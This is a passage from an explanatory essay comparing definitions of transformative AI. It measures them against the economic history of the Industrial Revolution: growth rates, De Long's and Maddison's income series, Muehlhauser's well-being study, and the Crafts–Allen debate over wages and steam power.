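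Surveillance is hard to classify. The table lists it as a narrow change, but Karnofsky allowed that it might drive a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that one could argue for a higher level, for example if surveillance made authoritarian governments much harder to remove. The disagreement is about politics rather than AI, because the same cameras and software could lead to either result.

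AI need not pass through the levels in order. Nuclear weapons changed warfare without leading, at least directly, to any broader transformation. A sudden advance could also take AI straight to the top level, without smaller transformations as a warning. Unlike the other levels, the top level has no single technology as its historical comparison. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone attribute past changes of that size to clusters of technologies, possibly interacting with other social factors. They suggest that AI might be an exception because it is a method that produces its own cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robot learning.

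### Growth rates and automated research

Later researchers tried to make the threshold more exact. Cotra (2020) needed a definition she could use for forecasting in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on transformative AI (TAI). She chose AI that could make the economy grow ten times as fast, as she explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. The factor of ten comes from the Industrial Revolution. World output grew by roughly 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 and by roughly 1 per cent a year after 1850. Today, the same increase would mean growth in world output of about 20 to 30 per cent a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. The world economy would then double every three or four years.

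Cotra's definition assumes that people use the AI wherever it is profitable, so slow adoption would not disqualify it. To estimate when such AI might exist, she considered how much computation it would take to train a single model that would cause the transition if copies of it worked everywhere. She described this simplification in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. The model had to be general, but "not necessarily full blown AGI".

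Also in 2021, Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* focused on one route to transformative AI, which he called PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI, whether one system or several, that can automate essentially all of the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. This is close to his earlier condition on science, but he dropped the requirement that people later credit a particular invention with changing the world. The definition sets a threshold of ability without specifying how much faster science has to go. Automating all research could produce results twice as fast or a hundred times as fast, and only the second seems likely to bring about the "qualitatively different future" he was writing about.

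According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. This measure excludes growth that comes only from buying more machines or working longer hours.

The same three economists described the technology quite differently when they organised a conference about it. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that they asked participants to assume the existence of a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It refers to millions of systems that match or surpass the brightest people in almost every intellectual field and work 10 to 100 times as fast.

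An ability threshold, such as a country of geniuses, is useful here because it leaves open whether transformative AI would multiply productivity growth. Defining transformative AI by that growth would settle the question in advance. The conference papers reach different answers. In one of them, Ben Jones argues that the gains from even unlimited machine intelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, regulators' approval and people's willingness to adopt the results.

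The term "transformative AI" is still used loosely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, models three possible paths for the economy up to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the most extreme, GDP grows by 15 per cent a year by 2030. The title applies "transformative" to all three, but the summary uses "transformative effects" only for the most extreme. Even 15 per cent is below the range that Coefficient Giving gives for Cotra's definition.

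### A doubling of growth

If AI raised the growth of the world economy from 3 per cent to 6 per cent a year for 20 years, output would grow 3.2-fold (1.06^20) instead of 1.8-fold (1.03^20). The world would then be 78 per cent richer than it would otherwise have been. Most people would readily call this a transformation in the ordinary sense of the word.

| Definition | Does the AI qualify? |
|---|---|
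| Karnofsky, rough definition | Probably not, but "comparable" leaves room for argument |
| Karnofsky, detailed definition | Depends on what the AI can do |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, middle level | Yes, if the change is broad and practically irreversible |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, top level | Probably not |
| Cotra | No, if people already use the AI wherever it is profitable |
| PASTA | Depends on whether the AI can automate research |
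| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Depends on where the growth comes from |

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution depends on how one measures the change. By Cotra's figures, the growth rate rose tenfold then, but here it only doubles, from 3 to 6 per cent a year. In percentage points, however, the increase was 0.9 then and is 3 here, so people would see their world change much faster than their ancestors did. The ratio seems the better guide to what Karnofsky meant, because he was interested in a break with everything before it. At 6 per cent a year, the economy would grow 3.2-fold in 20 years, which would take about 39 years at 3 per cent. If growth then fell back to 3 per cent, AI would have brought the future forward by about 19 years, which is a large change but not a new kind of economy. At 30 per cent a year, output would grow 190-fold in 20 years.

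Whether the case passes the productivity test depends on where the extra three points of growth come from. Suppose total factor productivity had been growing by 1 per cent a year, and more labour and capital supplied the other 2 points of growth. If AI adds all three extra points by improving how people use their resources, productivity growth rises to 4 per cent. This is four times the old rate, which meets a threshold of three times the average but not one of five times.

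But the growth could also come largely from capital deepening, which, as RAND explains, happens when workers have more or better machines, tools and software. In the production function Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), output grows at approximately g_A + α × g_K + (1 − α) × g_L, where each g is the growth rate of the quantity in its subscript. If productivity growth rises only to 1.5 per cent, capital has to supply the other 2.5 points. With α at 0.4, the capital stock would have to grow 6.25 percentage points a year faster than before (2.5 / 0.4), perhaps because companies were rapidly building data centres and robots. The world would get just as rich, but the AI would not count as transformative.

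Growth figures alone are not enough to determine whether AI meets the definitions based on ability. AI that helped every worker a little might double growth without being able to replace anyone, so it would neither be PASTA nor meet Karnofsky's condition on jobs. If regulators kept AI out of most industries, the world economy might grow by only 6 per cent even though existing software could have produced growth of 30 per cent. That software would still meet Cotra's definition.

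### Whether the term works only in hindsight

If transformative AI is defined by how society eventually changes, an official who wants to know in 2035 whether it exists yet may have to wait until 2080 to find out, and by then the answer will be of no use to her.

Even in hindsight, it may be hard to tell whether AI was transformative. For AI to meet Karnofsky's condition on science, people have to agree on which technology did most to drive the transition, and historians still disagree about this for the Industrial Revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that steam power is the obvious candidate but that scholars don't widely accept its singular importance. Separating the effect of software from that of new energy sources, cheaper robots or better government would be at least as hard, since all of these might arrive together. Economic statistics could also miss part of the change.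 In a paper that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, Coyle and Poquiz argue that GDP leaves out much of the value of free digital goods and of improvements in personalised services.

Karnofsky called even his detailed definition of transformative AI "far from precise". He wanted it to help people imagine how they might judge, at some future time, whether transformative AI had arrived, and arguably never meant the term as a way to date an event. His immediate task was to decide which causes to fund, which only requires sorting possible developments roughly by size. A grant-maker can see that software capable of replacing most scientists is in a different class from a better spam filter without knowing exactly where the boundary is.

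The definitions based on ability partly avoid the problem, because examiners could test a system as soon as it existed. But anyone who calls PASTA transformative is also forecasting that automated research would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If that forecast were wrong, the system would still be PASTA. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone make the forecast explicit by defining each level by the change that AI has the potential to cause, since no one can be sure of its effects in advance. The drawback is that two people who agree about everything a system can do may still put it on different levels.

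The reply is convincing for decisions about what to study or fund, which people have to make before they have the evidence. It doesn't help the official in 2035, who would do better to ask about a particular ability or economic figure. Even rough sorting requires a fair idea of how much changed in the Industrial Revolution, and the misunderstandings Muehlhauser described suggest that many readers of the definition lacked one.

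## How much life changed after the Industrial Revolution

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), Muehlhauser tried to work out how much human well-being differed before and after the Industrial Revolution, whether any other change in recorded history was as large, and how bad a catastrophe would have to be to undo it. The study grew out of his work for Open Philanthropy, but he published it as a personal project because checking it to the organisation's standard would have taken too long.

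He listed the aspects of well-being that seemed most fundamental to him, looked for a measure of each with estimates going back to about 1000 BCE, and charted the results up to 2000 CE. He counted the years before 1760 as pre-industrial and those after 1800 as post-industrial. He found no usable long-run figures for happiness or for social life, such as trust and the quality of relationships. He settled on six measures of health, wealth and what he called empowerment. The income figures come from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), by the economist Bradford De Long. The figures on life expectancy and poverty come mostly from the economist Max Roser, those on energy and war from the historian Ian Morris, and those on democracy from Polity IV, a dataset that rates how democratic governments are.

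| Measure | Source | Area | Before the Industrial Revolution | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Roser and others | World | About 25 to 30 years | About 36 years higher by 2000 |
| GDP per capita | De Long | World | About $90 to $200 | $6,539 in 2000 |
| People in extreme poverty | Roser | World | Nearly everyone | A falling share since 1820 |
| Energy capture per person | Morris | Leading regions of West and East | Very slow rise | Steep rise from soon after 1800 |
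| War-making capacity | Morris | Leading regions of West and East | Below 0.2 points until 1600 | 250 points for the West in 2000 |
| People living in democracies | Polity IV | World | Roughly none | Steep rise from 0.69% in 1800 |

Energy capture is the energy a society obtains from food, fuel and raw materials, measured in kilocalories per person per day. Muehlhauser used war-making capacity to represent technology in general, though it is an odd measure of well-being. A society that can fly bombs around the world in hours can also fly passengers and medicines that quickly, and people have always kept unusually good records of their wars.

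All six curves bend sharply soon after 1800. World life expectancy may have varied by as much as five years before industrialization. It later rose by 36 years, about seven times as much. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add only 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States. It would add less elsewhere, because people in poorer countries more often die of something else first.

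### Income per person

De Long estimates that world GDP per capita stayed between about $90 and $200 until 1800, then rose to $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. These figures are in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for inflation and for price differences between countries. Income grew about 22-fold from 1850 to 2000, doubling every 34 years on average, or growing about 2 per cent a year.

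Much of this increase comes from an adjustment for new goods. Historians of GDP usually value past output at recent prices, which doesn't account for goods that didn't exist then. De Long wrote that he would be extremely unhappy to receive his current income if he could spend it only on the kinds of things made before 1800. He estimated that about three-quarters of the world's spending in the 1990s went to goods that had not existed in 1800. If older goods make up only a quarter of spending, the range of goods has grown about fourfold, so he multiplied the growth in income since 1800 by four. He called this choice somewhat arbitrary and also published the figures without it. In the unadjusted series, income rises from $722 in 1800 to $6,103 in 2000, an 8.5-fold increase instead of a 34-fold one.

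The adjustment also makes the bend look sharper. Between 1800 and 1850, income grows by 54 per cent in the series Muehlhauser charted but by only 9 per cent in the unadjusted one. Most of the apparent growth in those years therefore comes from a correction that De Long chose to start in 1800.

Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, prefers the unadjusted series. He argues that a fair version of De Long's thought experiment would also replace De Long's memories with those of someone who grew up around 1800, who might not miss what he had never known. This is a good objection if GDP is meant to measure how satisfied people feel, but a weaker one if it is meant to measure what they can do, since a parent in 1800 could lose a child for lack of antibiotics without ever having heard of them. But Muehlhauser's study already counts that loss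 under life expectancy, which is another reason to leave it out of income.

De Long took his figures for the years after 1820 from the economist Angus Maddison, whose successors at the Maddison Project have since revised them. In the project's 2023 release, world GDP per capita rises by 1,271 per cent between 1820 and 2020, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024). That makes the 2020 figure 13.7 times the 1820 figure.

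| Series | Period | Increase | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Long, adjusted for new goods | 1850–2000 | 22-fold | 2.1% | 34 years |
| De Long, unadjusted | 1850–2000 | 7.7-fold | 1.4% | 51 years |
| De Long, adjusted for new goods | 1800–2000 | 34-fold | 1.8% | 39 years |
| De Long, unadjusted | 1800–2000 | 8.5-fold | 1.1% | 65 years |
| Maddison Project, 2023 release | 1820–2020 | 13.7-fold | 1.3% | 53 years |

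The current data are much closer to De Long's unadjusted series, especially as they include the fast growth of 2000 to 2020 and leave out the slow growth of 1800 to 1820. They are not settled either, since Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, found a tenfold increase up to 2010, and ten more years of growth probably explain only part of the difference from the current figure. All of these increases are enormous, but someone who expects AI to raise incomes as much as the Industrial Revolution did could mean an eightfold rise or a 34-fold one, depending on how they count new goods.

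### Where the early figures come from

No one collected figures on world income in 1000 CE, so De Long estimated it from population growth. He compared Maddison's data with population growth between 1820 and the Second World War, and found that GDP per capita was $1,165 higher when the world's population was growing one percentage point a year faster. He assumed this relationship also held in earlier times, because poor societies have more surviving children when there is more to eat. He then used estimates of how fast population was growing in those times to infer how much people must have been producing.

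The early part of his income series is therefore a population series converted into dollars. For example, it shows income falling by a third between 1000 and 1300. In the estimates he used, population grew by 21 per cent in the eleventh century, 13 per cent in the twelfth and not at all in the thirteenth. The fall in income comes entirely from this slowdown, and it would disappear if the population estimates were wrong.

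Newberry concludes that all long-run estimates of world population are surprisingly poor. Researchers mostly make small changes to earlier estimates, so the agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. Many rely on a 1978 atlas whose authors joked that on rare occasions they had "pulled figures out of the sky". De Long also wrote that the similarity of the estimates did not mean they were correct. When Equitable Growth reprinted his paper in 2014, he added that his thinking had changed on several issues and that the work needed updating.

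The evidence for some countries has improved. Maddison's original dataset had 158 observations for years before 1820, and the 2023 release has close to 2,800, according to documentation reproduced in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024). Many of these are also indirect, since researchers infer income from wages and the share of people living in towns. The release's regional estimates begin only in 1820, so Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) has to use Maddison's older growth rates to extend the newer data on world income back to the year 1.

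Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, a post by an ancient historian, disputes the idea that income per person did not grow before 1800. Muehlhauser himself cites the historian Willem Jongman, who thinks pre-industrial incomes ranged from near subsistence to about three times that level and that Rome had a period of real growth. Such differences would have mattered a great deal to a Roman labourer, but they are small compared with a 14-fold rise in the world average.

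The other measures have similar gaps. CarwilBJ, in *CarwilBJ's Twitter Archive*, complained that some of Muehlhauser's data just project the situation around 1800 back to the beginning of time. This is partly fair. For life expectancy and poverty, Muehlhauser drew a smooth, slowly changing line to represent what historians generally believe. Polity IV begins in 1800, so he entered zero for democracy in every earlier year. The levels are probably about right, since every regional estimate he found of ancient or medieval life expectancy was below 45 years. But the smooth lines are not evidence that little happened. Morris's data follow whichever regions of the West and East were most developed at the time, and Muehlhauser guessed that the curve for the whole world's energy use would bend less sharply.

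### Linear and logarithmic charts

Muehlhauser used linear axes, on which each step up adds the same amount. *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?*, a blog post about the study, objects that on such a chart even growth at a constant rate looks like a long flat stretch followed by an explosion. For example, if income had doubled every 500 years from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE, it would have risen from 1 to 64, with about half of the rise in the last 500 years. If relative progress is what matters, the date of the apparent explosion depends on the scale of the chart.

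On a logarithmic axis, each step up multiplies by the same factor, so steady growth appears as a straight line and faster growth as a steeper one. The slope of the line is the growth rate. De Long's unadjusted figures give these average rates:

| Period | Growth of income per person, per year | Growth of total output, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.01% | 0.10% |
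| 1500–1800 | 0.11% | 0.37% |
| 1800–1900 | 0.56% | 1.16% |
| 1900–2000 | 1.59% | 2.97% |

Income per person grew about 14 times as fast in the twentieth century as it did between 1500 and 1800. The change seems to have been more gradual than a single sharp turn, because growth had already sped up before 1800 and sped up again after 1900. Total output accelerated in every period. According to the blog post, readers who analysed Muehlhauser's data found that it fitted a "double exponential", in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, better than steady growth. The post still suggests that poor records might hide slow progress in the distant past.

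The choice of measure matters even more for the agricultural revolution, the other half of Karnofsky's comparison. In De Long's unadjusted series, income per person rises by only 22 per cent between 10,000 BCE and 3000 BCE, while population more than triples, from 4 million to 14 million. Newberry finds two transitions in the history of population, one with farming and one with industry, but only one in income per person. A change comparable to the agricultural revolution could therefore greatly increase the population while making people hardly any richer.

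### Disasters and the 15 per cent threshold

Muehlhauser also asked whether any disaster had changed the long-run course of human well-being. He listed the deadliest events that lasted no more than three decades and estimated what share of the world's population each had killed. These are some of them:

| Event | Years | Share of world population killed |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1345–1353 | 9.7% |
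| Genghis Khan's conquests | 1206–1227 | 9.5% |
| An Lushan Rebellion in China | 755–763 | 5.6% |
| Influenza pandemic | 1918–1919 | 3.3% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 2.9% |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 0.8% |

None of them changed the long-run trends or even had a lasting effect on the size of the world's population. The estimates De Long used put that population at 370 million in 1340, 350 million in 1400 and 425 million in 1500.

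The death tolls are rough estimates. For the Black Death, Muehlhauser's lowest plausible figure was about 21 million and his highest about 68 million, which would be about 5 per cent and 18 per cent of the world's population. He used the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product), which is about 38 million.

The test is also weaker than it looks, because a smooth line through the fourteenth century can't show what the plague did to life expectancy. Muehlhauser accepted that true data would have downward spikes, but he thought life expectancy recovered quickly each time. A disaster could also have prevented an improvement, which no chart would show. For instance, the ancient Greeks had a working steam engine, so perhaps some later collapse delayed industrialisation by centuries. Muehlhauser doubted this, though not with strong confidence, because the Industrial Revolution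 seems to have needed several conditions at once and he saw little sign that all the others had been in place.

He then considered what it would take to cause a "reverse industrial revolution", which would return well-being to roughly its pre-industrial level within a century or two. The Black Death is a poor guide because it struck farming societies, where a plague left survivors with more land each and they could end up better off. An industrial economy that depends on continued growth might be easier to disrupt.

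He started instead from the deadliest events since industrialisation. The First World War and the influenza pandemic came so close together that he counted them as one catastrophe, which killed 4.1 per cent of the world's population (0.8 per cent from the war and 3.3 per cent from the pandemic). Even this did not seem to have come close to reversing the gains. He guessed that he should begin to worry seriously at four times that loss, or 16.4 per cent, which he rounded to 15 per cent to avoid false precision. That was about 1.1 billion people when he wrote.

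Muehlhauser says he chose the factor of four "somewhat arbitrarily", and nothing in the data supports it over another number. A factor of three would have given about 12 per cent, and a factor of six about 25 per cent. By his estimates, no disaster since the Industrial Revolution has quickly killed more than 5 per cent of humanity, so there is no experience to draw on. He quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who compares the situation to that of someone looking after a sapling who knows little about trees. If the sapling suddenly lost 40 per cent of its branches, that person could not be confident that it would still grow into a great redwood.

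The 15 per cent figure is therefore the point at which one researcher would start to worry, not an estimate of how much loss civilisation can survive. It also covers only deaths. Muehlhauser thought a worldwide authoritarian government could reverse much of the progress since 1800 while killing far fewer than a billion people.

### Happiness, slavery and causes

It is hard to say whether people became happier. People who live today in conditions like those before the Industrial Revolution tend to report much lower well-being than most, which suggests that happiness rose along with income. But people get used to their circumstances, and a medieval farmer would not have compared his life with a modern one.

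Muehlhauser thought the share of people who were not enslaved might measure political freedom better than democracy does. He began collecting estimates but ran out of time, and he changed his mind more than once about what the curve would look like. Slavery had declined in northern Europe long before 1800, and most countries abolished it after that. However, the historians he quotes report that the number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to four million in 1860, and that slavery within Africa was still expanding at that time. On this measure, life may have become worse for many people in the decades when the other curves turned upwards.

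He also assumed, for convenience, that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause of all the changes he charted, which he admitted was "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove". If vaccination and political reform would have lengthened lives and spread democracy even without steam power, AI could raise output as much as the Industrial Revolution did without bringing similar gains in health or freedom.

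## How fast industrialisation came and who gained from it

Muehlhauser's charts span 3,000 years, so a change that took a century looks almost instantaneous on them. Economic historians have much better figures for Britain, where industrialisation began, and can work out how quickly output grew there and who received the extra income. Both matter to the comparison with AI, because a change as large as the Industrial Revolution could come quickly or slowly, and could benefit most people or only a few in its first decades.

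### Slow growth in the first decades

Economic historians used to think that British productivity surged after 1800. As late as 1981, Charles Feinstein estimated that total factor productivity grew by 0.2 per cent a year before 1800 and by 1.3 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley then revised the growth of output sharply downwards. Cotton and iron did grow very quickly, but most people worked in trades that had changed little. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 per cent of the workforce, according to Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. An earlier paper, Crafts (2003), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, breaks down British growth as follows, in per cent a year:

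| Period | GDP growth | From more capital | From more labour | From total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 1780–1831 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 1831–1873 | 2.4 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Total factor productivity takes more than 230 years to double at 0.3 per cent a year. Using newer annual data, Crafts found that output per worker rose by only 16 per cent between 1770 and 1820. At 2 per cent annual growth, that rise would take less than eight years.

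These decades were still remarkable because real wages rose even though the population was growing by 1.13 per cent a year. According to models of the earlier British economy, it could support population growth of slightly less than 0.5 per cent a year before wages began to fall. Crafts calculates that, under the old pattern, the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Instead, real wages rose by about 12 per cent. Innovation also continued, and productivity growth reached 0.6 to 0.8 per cent a year after 1830. Crafts follows the historian Joel Mokyr in treating this sustained innovation as the key feature of the Industrial Revolution.

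### Why steam took so long

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but it added almost nothing to British productivity for 60 years. Growth accounting estimates how much a type of equipment adds to growth in output per worker by multiplying its share of national income by the growth rate of that equipment per worker. Between 1800 and 1830, steam power per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, but income from steam engines was only 0.4 per cent of national income. Steam therefore added about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, or roughly 0.6 per cent over the 30 years.

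Steam's contribution, including railways, rose to 0.20 points a year in 1830–1850 and peaked at about 0.4 points in 1850–1870. Crafts attributes about two-thirds of that peak to railways. The version published a year later, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

The main reason for the delay was that early engines burned too much coal. Watt's engine used less than half as much coal as its predecessor for the same power, but waterwheels were still cheaper in many places, and in 1830 water and steam each supplied 160,000 horsepower. High-pressure engines more than halved coal use again. They needed stronger boilers, which became economical for textile mills only in the 1840s, and engineers worked much harder on high pressure after 1850, once they understood from the theory of heat why it saved fuel. In a typical Lancashire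 mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but only £8 in 1870. By then Britain had about two million horsepower of steam.

Other general purpose technologies have followed a similar pattern. Inventors have to add what the first version lacks, and firms then have to rebuild their workplaces and train people to use it. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, for example, gained little if the motor turned the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own small motor and arranging the building around the flow of work, which usually had to wait until a new factory was worth building. Electricity took about 40 years to deliver its main boost to American growth, half the 80 years that Crafts's 2003 paper gives for steam in Britain.

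Growth accounting could understate steam's importance because it leaves out steam's help to other industries. Before 1850 this help was probably small. Inventors first developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and canals had already allowed Manchester and Birmingham to grow. After 1850 the help may have been much larger, as better engines made bigger factories practical and steamships lowered the cost of trade. Correcting for this would raise steam's total contribution but concentrate it even more in the later period. The method also can't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, since investors would have put their money into something else.

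The early growth must therefore have come mostly from other sources. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone draw on Robert Ayres, who divides the first industrial revolution into two clusters of technologies. He dates the first, a move from water power to large-scale use of coal, to 1770–1800. Those dates fit the inventions better than their use, because waterwheels still supplied more than three times as much power as steam in 1800. The famous machines came first, and many smaller improvements later made them profitable. Half of the most important 0.5 per cent of British patents between 1702 and 1841 dated from 1794 or earlier, but half of all patents in that period came after 1823.

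If AI follows this pattern, even a system that proves as important as the steam engine could have little effect on national productivity for years. A small early effect wouldn't show whether the eventual effect will be large or small, since a technology that stays unimportant also has little effect at first.

### Wages and profits

Workers gained little from the early growth. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared output per worker with real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. He named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845, as that period was ending.

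Allen explains the pause in wage growth by a shortage of capital. The new technology needed mills, machines and housing for workers, and employers could not easily make up for a lack of these by hiring more people. The annual return on capital therefore rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Workers saved almost nothing, so investment came from landlords and capitalists, who saved roughly 14 per cent of rents and 20 per cent of profits. Higher profits paid for more investment, until there was enough capital to match the technology and wages could rise with productivity. Allen built a mathematical model of this process and set its parameters using the division of income in 1770 and 1860. The model reproduced when wage growth picked up between those dates, although he had not built that timing in.

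Crafts disputes Allen's account of who gained. He corrects the 46 per cent rise in output per worker to 39 per cent and objects to how Allen calculated labour's share of national income. Allen adjusted wages for the prices of what workers bought, which is the right way to measure their living standards. But labour's share of income depends on the prices of what workers produced.

Suppose a weaver's wage stays at £20 while he learns to make twice as much cloth and the price of cloth halves. The cloth he makes sells for the same total as before, so his share of the proceeds has not changed. But if he spends his wage on bread, and bread costs what it always did, he is no better off even though his output has doubled. The people who buy cloth have gained, and in Britain's case many of them lived abroad. Crafts's figures show how much the choice of prices matters (1770 = 100):

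| Year | Output per worker | Wages, adjusted for the cost of living | Wages, adjusted for the price of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 |
| 1830 | 124.7 | 114.3 | 124.3 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 |

Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 44.4 per cent in 1860, but Crafts estimates that it rose over the same period, to 60.2 per cent. In Crafts's figures, profits grew from 17.2 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31.3 per cent in 1860, mostly at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 21.8 to 8.5 per cent. On Crafts's view, workers' living standards stagnated mainly because the whole economy grew slowly.

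Allen and Crafts disagree much less about living standards. Crafts uses Allen's wage series, in which a worker in 1830 could buy only 14 per cent more than in 1770. In more optimistic series, real wages rose between 1780 and 1840 by 46.5 per cent (Gregory Clark) or 35 per cent (Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf). Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either series to Allen's, though doing so would have helped his case. Slow wage growth therefore seems fairly well supported, even if its exact rate is uncertain.

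Averages also hide large losses for some workers. Handloom weavers' weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, because mechanised spinning increased the demand for their work. Then the power loom spread, and by 1830 their pay was back to 75 pence. Someone who became a weaver at 15 in 1805 would have seen the going rate fall by almost three-quarters by the age of 40. The number of handloom weavers fell from about 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. New occupations appeared at the same time, and the share of families in the lower middle class rose from 8.6 per cent in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846, but middle-aged weavers could not necessarily move into jobs such as clerical work.

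### Hours, health and regions

People also worked longer hours. Gallardo Albarrán (2022), in *Industrialization, health and human welfare*, reports that working time in England rose from roughly 2,500 to 3,200 hours a year between 1760 and 1850, with the increase ending by about 1800. If output per worker rose by 44 per cent between 1770 and 1840, as in Crafts's figures, this 28 per cent rise in hours means that output per hour may have risen by only about 12 per cent. Historians have to infer these hours from sources such as the witnesses' accounts from London and the north of England that Voth used in *The Longest Years*.

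Gallardo Albarrán and Herman de Jong combined income, life expectancy, working hours and inequality into a single measure of welfare. It fell by about 0.3 per cent a year from 1760 to 1800 and rose by 0.7 per cent a year from 1800 to 1850. Life expectancy, by contrast, rose by five years before 1800 and then stagnated. The early fall in welfare is less certain than the later rise because it depends partly on an estimate that real wages fell by almost 0.3 per cent a year before 1800. In the series Crafts used, real wages rose at about that rate from 1770. Using that series might turn the fall in welfare into a small gain.

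The industrial regions had both the fastest wage growth and some of the lowest life expectancies. Maw reports in *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* that real wages rose quickly in the north of England after about 1770 and stagnated in the rural south, so the slow national average combines the two. But around 1840, life expectancy at birth was 45 years in rural Surrey and only 25 in Manchester, the leading factory town. Factories were probably not the whole cause, since life expectancy was 26 in Liverpool and 29 in Bristol, which were mainly ports, but 35 in industrial Leeds. Crowding and dirty water may have mattered at least as much.

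The average measured height of British men also fell, which suggests that children were eating worse or falling ill more often. But many of the measurements come from army recruits. If better jobs drew taller men away from the army, the average recruit would have become shorter even if the average man had not.

Optimists reply that the right comparison is with places that did not industrialise. British workers earned more than workers elsewhere in Europe and far more than most in Asia, and they were taller on average than continental Europeans. On this view, people were poor in 1800 because industrialisation had not come sooner. Nearly everyone today is better off than nearly everyone who lived before 1800, which is a strong argument that industrialisation was good in the long run. But it does not show that people who lived through the early decades benefited, and Britain's lead in wages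 began in the 1720s, before industrialisation could have caused it.

### One break or a long acceleration

Researchers also disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution was a break with the past or the latest part of a much longer acceleration. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued for acceleration. He reasoned that growth should speed up as the population gets larger, because more people have more ideas, better technology produces more food, and more food supports more people. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a more flexible version of this idea to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE.

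In Roodman's model, leaving out its random element, the growth rate is g = s × Y^B, where Y is output and s is a constant. If B is 0, the economy grows at a steady rate. If B is 1, as Kremer found for population, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, so the growth rate rises by 46 per cent with each doubling, and each doubling takes about a third less time than the one before. These doubling times add up to a finite total, so output would become infinite after 1/(B × g) years, where g is the starting growth rate. If growth starts at 3 per cent a year, this would take about 61 years.

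No economy can become infinite, so the pattern must eventually fail. It seems to have failed in the twentieth century, when people in richer countries stopped having larger families as their incomes rose.

In 2000, Robin Hanson proposed a different account, dividing history into three "growth modes" (hunting, farming and industry), each with a roughly steady growth rate much higher than the one before. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains why the choice of account matters for forecasts. If the current mode continues, growth will be slower than under continuous acceleration, but a much faster mode could begin at some point. Hanson extrapolated that the economy might then double every few days or weeks, a very bold conclusion to draw from only two earlier jumps.

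In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel questioned whether the early data can support either account. He rejected the idea that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to output for most of history, and thought growth before modern times may have followed no simple pattern. Roodman replied that growth can accelerate without its rate being exactly proportional to output, but he accepted that the acceleration may have come in bursts. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it implied only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as the estimate for 1820, which hints at a break but doesn't prove one.

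Garfinkel's doubts about the data seem right. De Long inferred his early income figures from population growth, so finding that growth rose with output by fitting a model to them partly reproduces De Long's own assumption. Karnofsky's argument about the coming century draws on the idea of long-run acceleration, but he calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*.

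The British figures are much better and show productivity growth rising in steps over about a century, with no sudden jump. De Long, in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, “The Singularity Is in Our Past”* (2017), also divides the change into two long stages: 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities, and 1870 to 2010, which set the new pattern of life. A gradual change in Britain can still be a break in world history, because a century is short compared with the history of farming.

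### Ten times bigger and ten times faster

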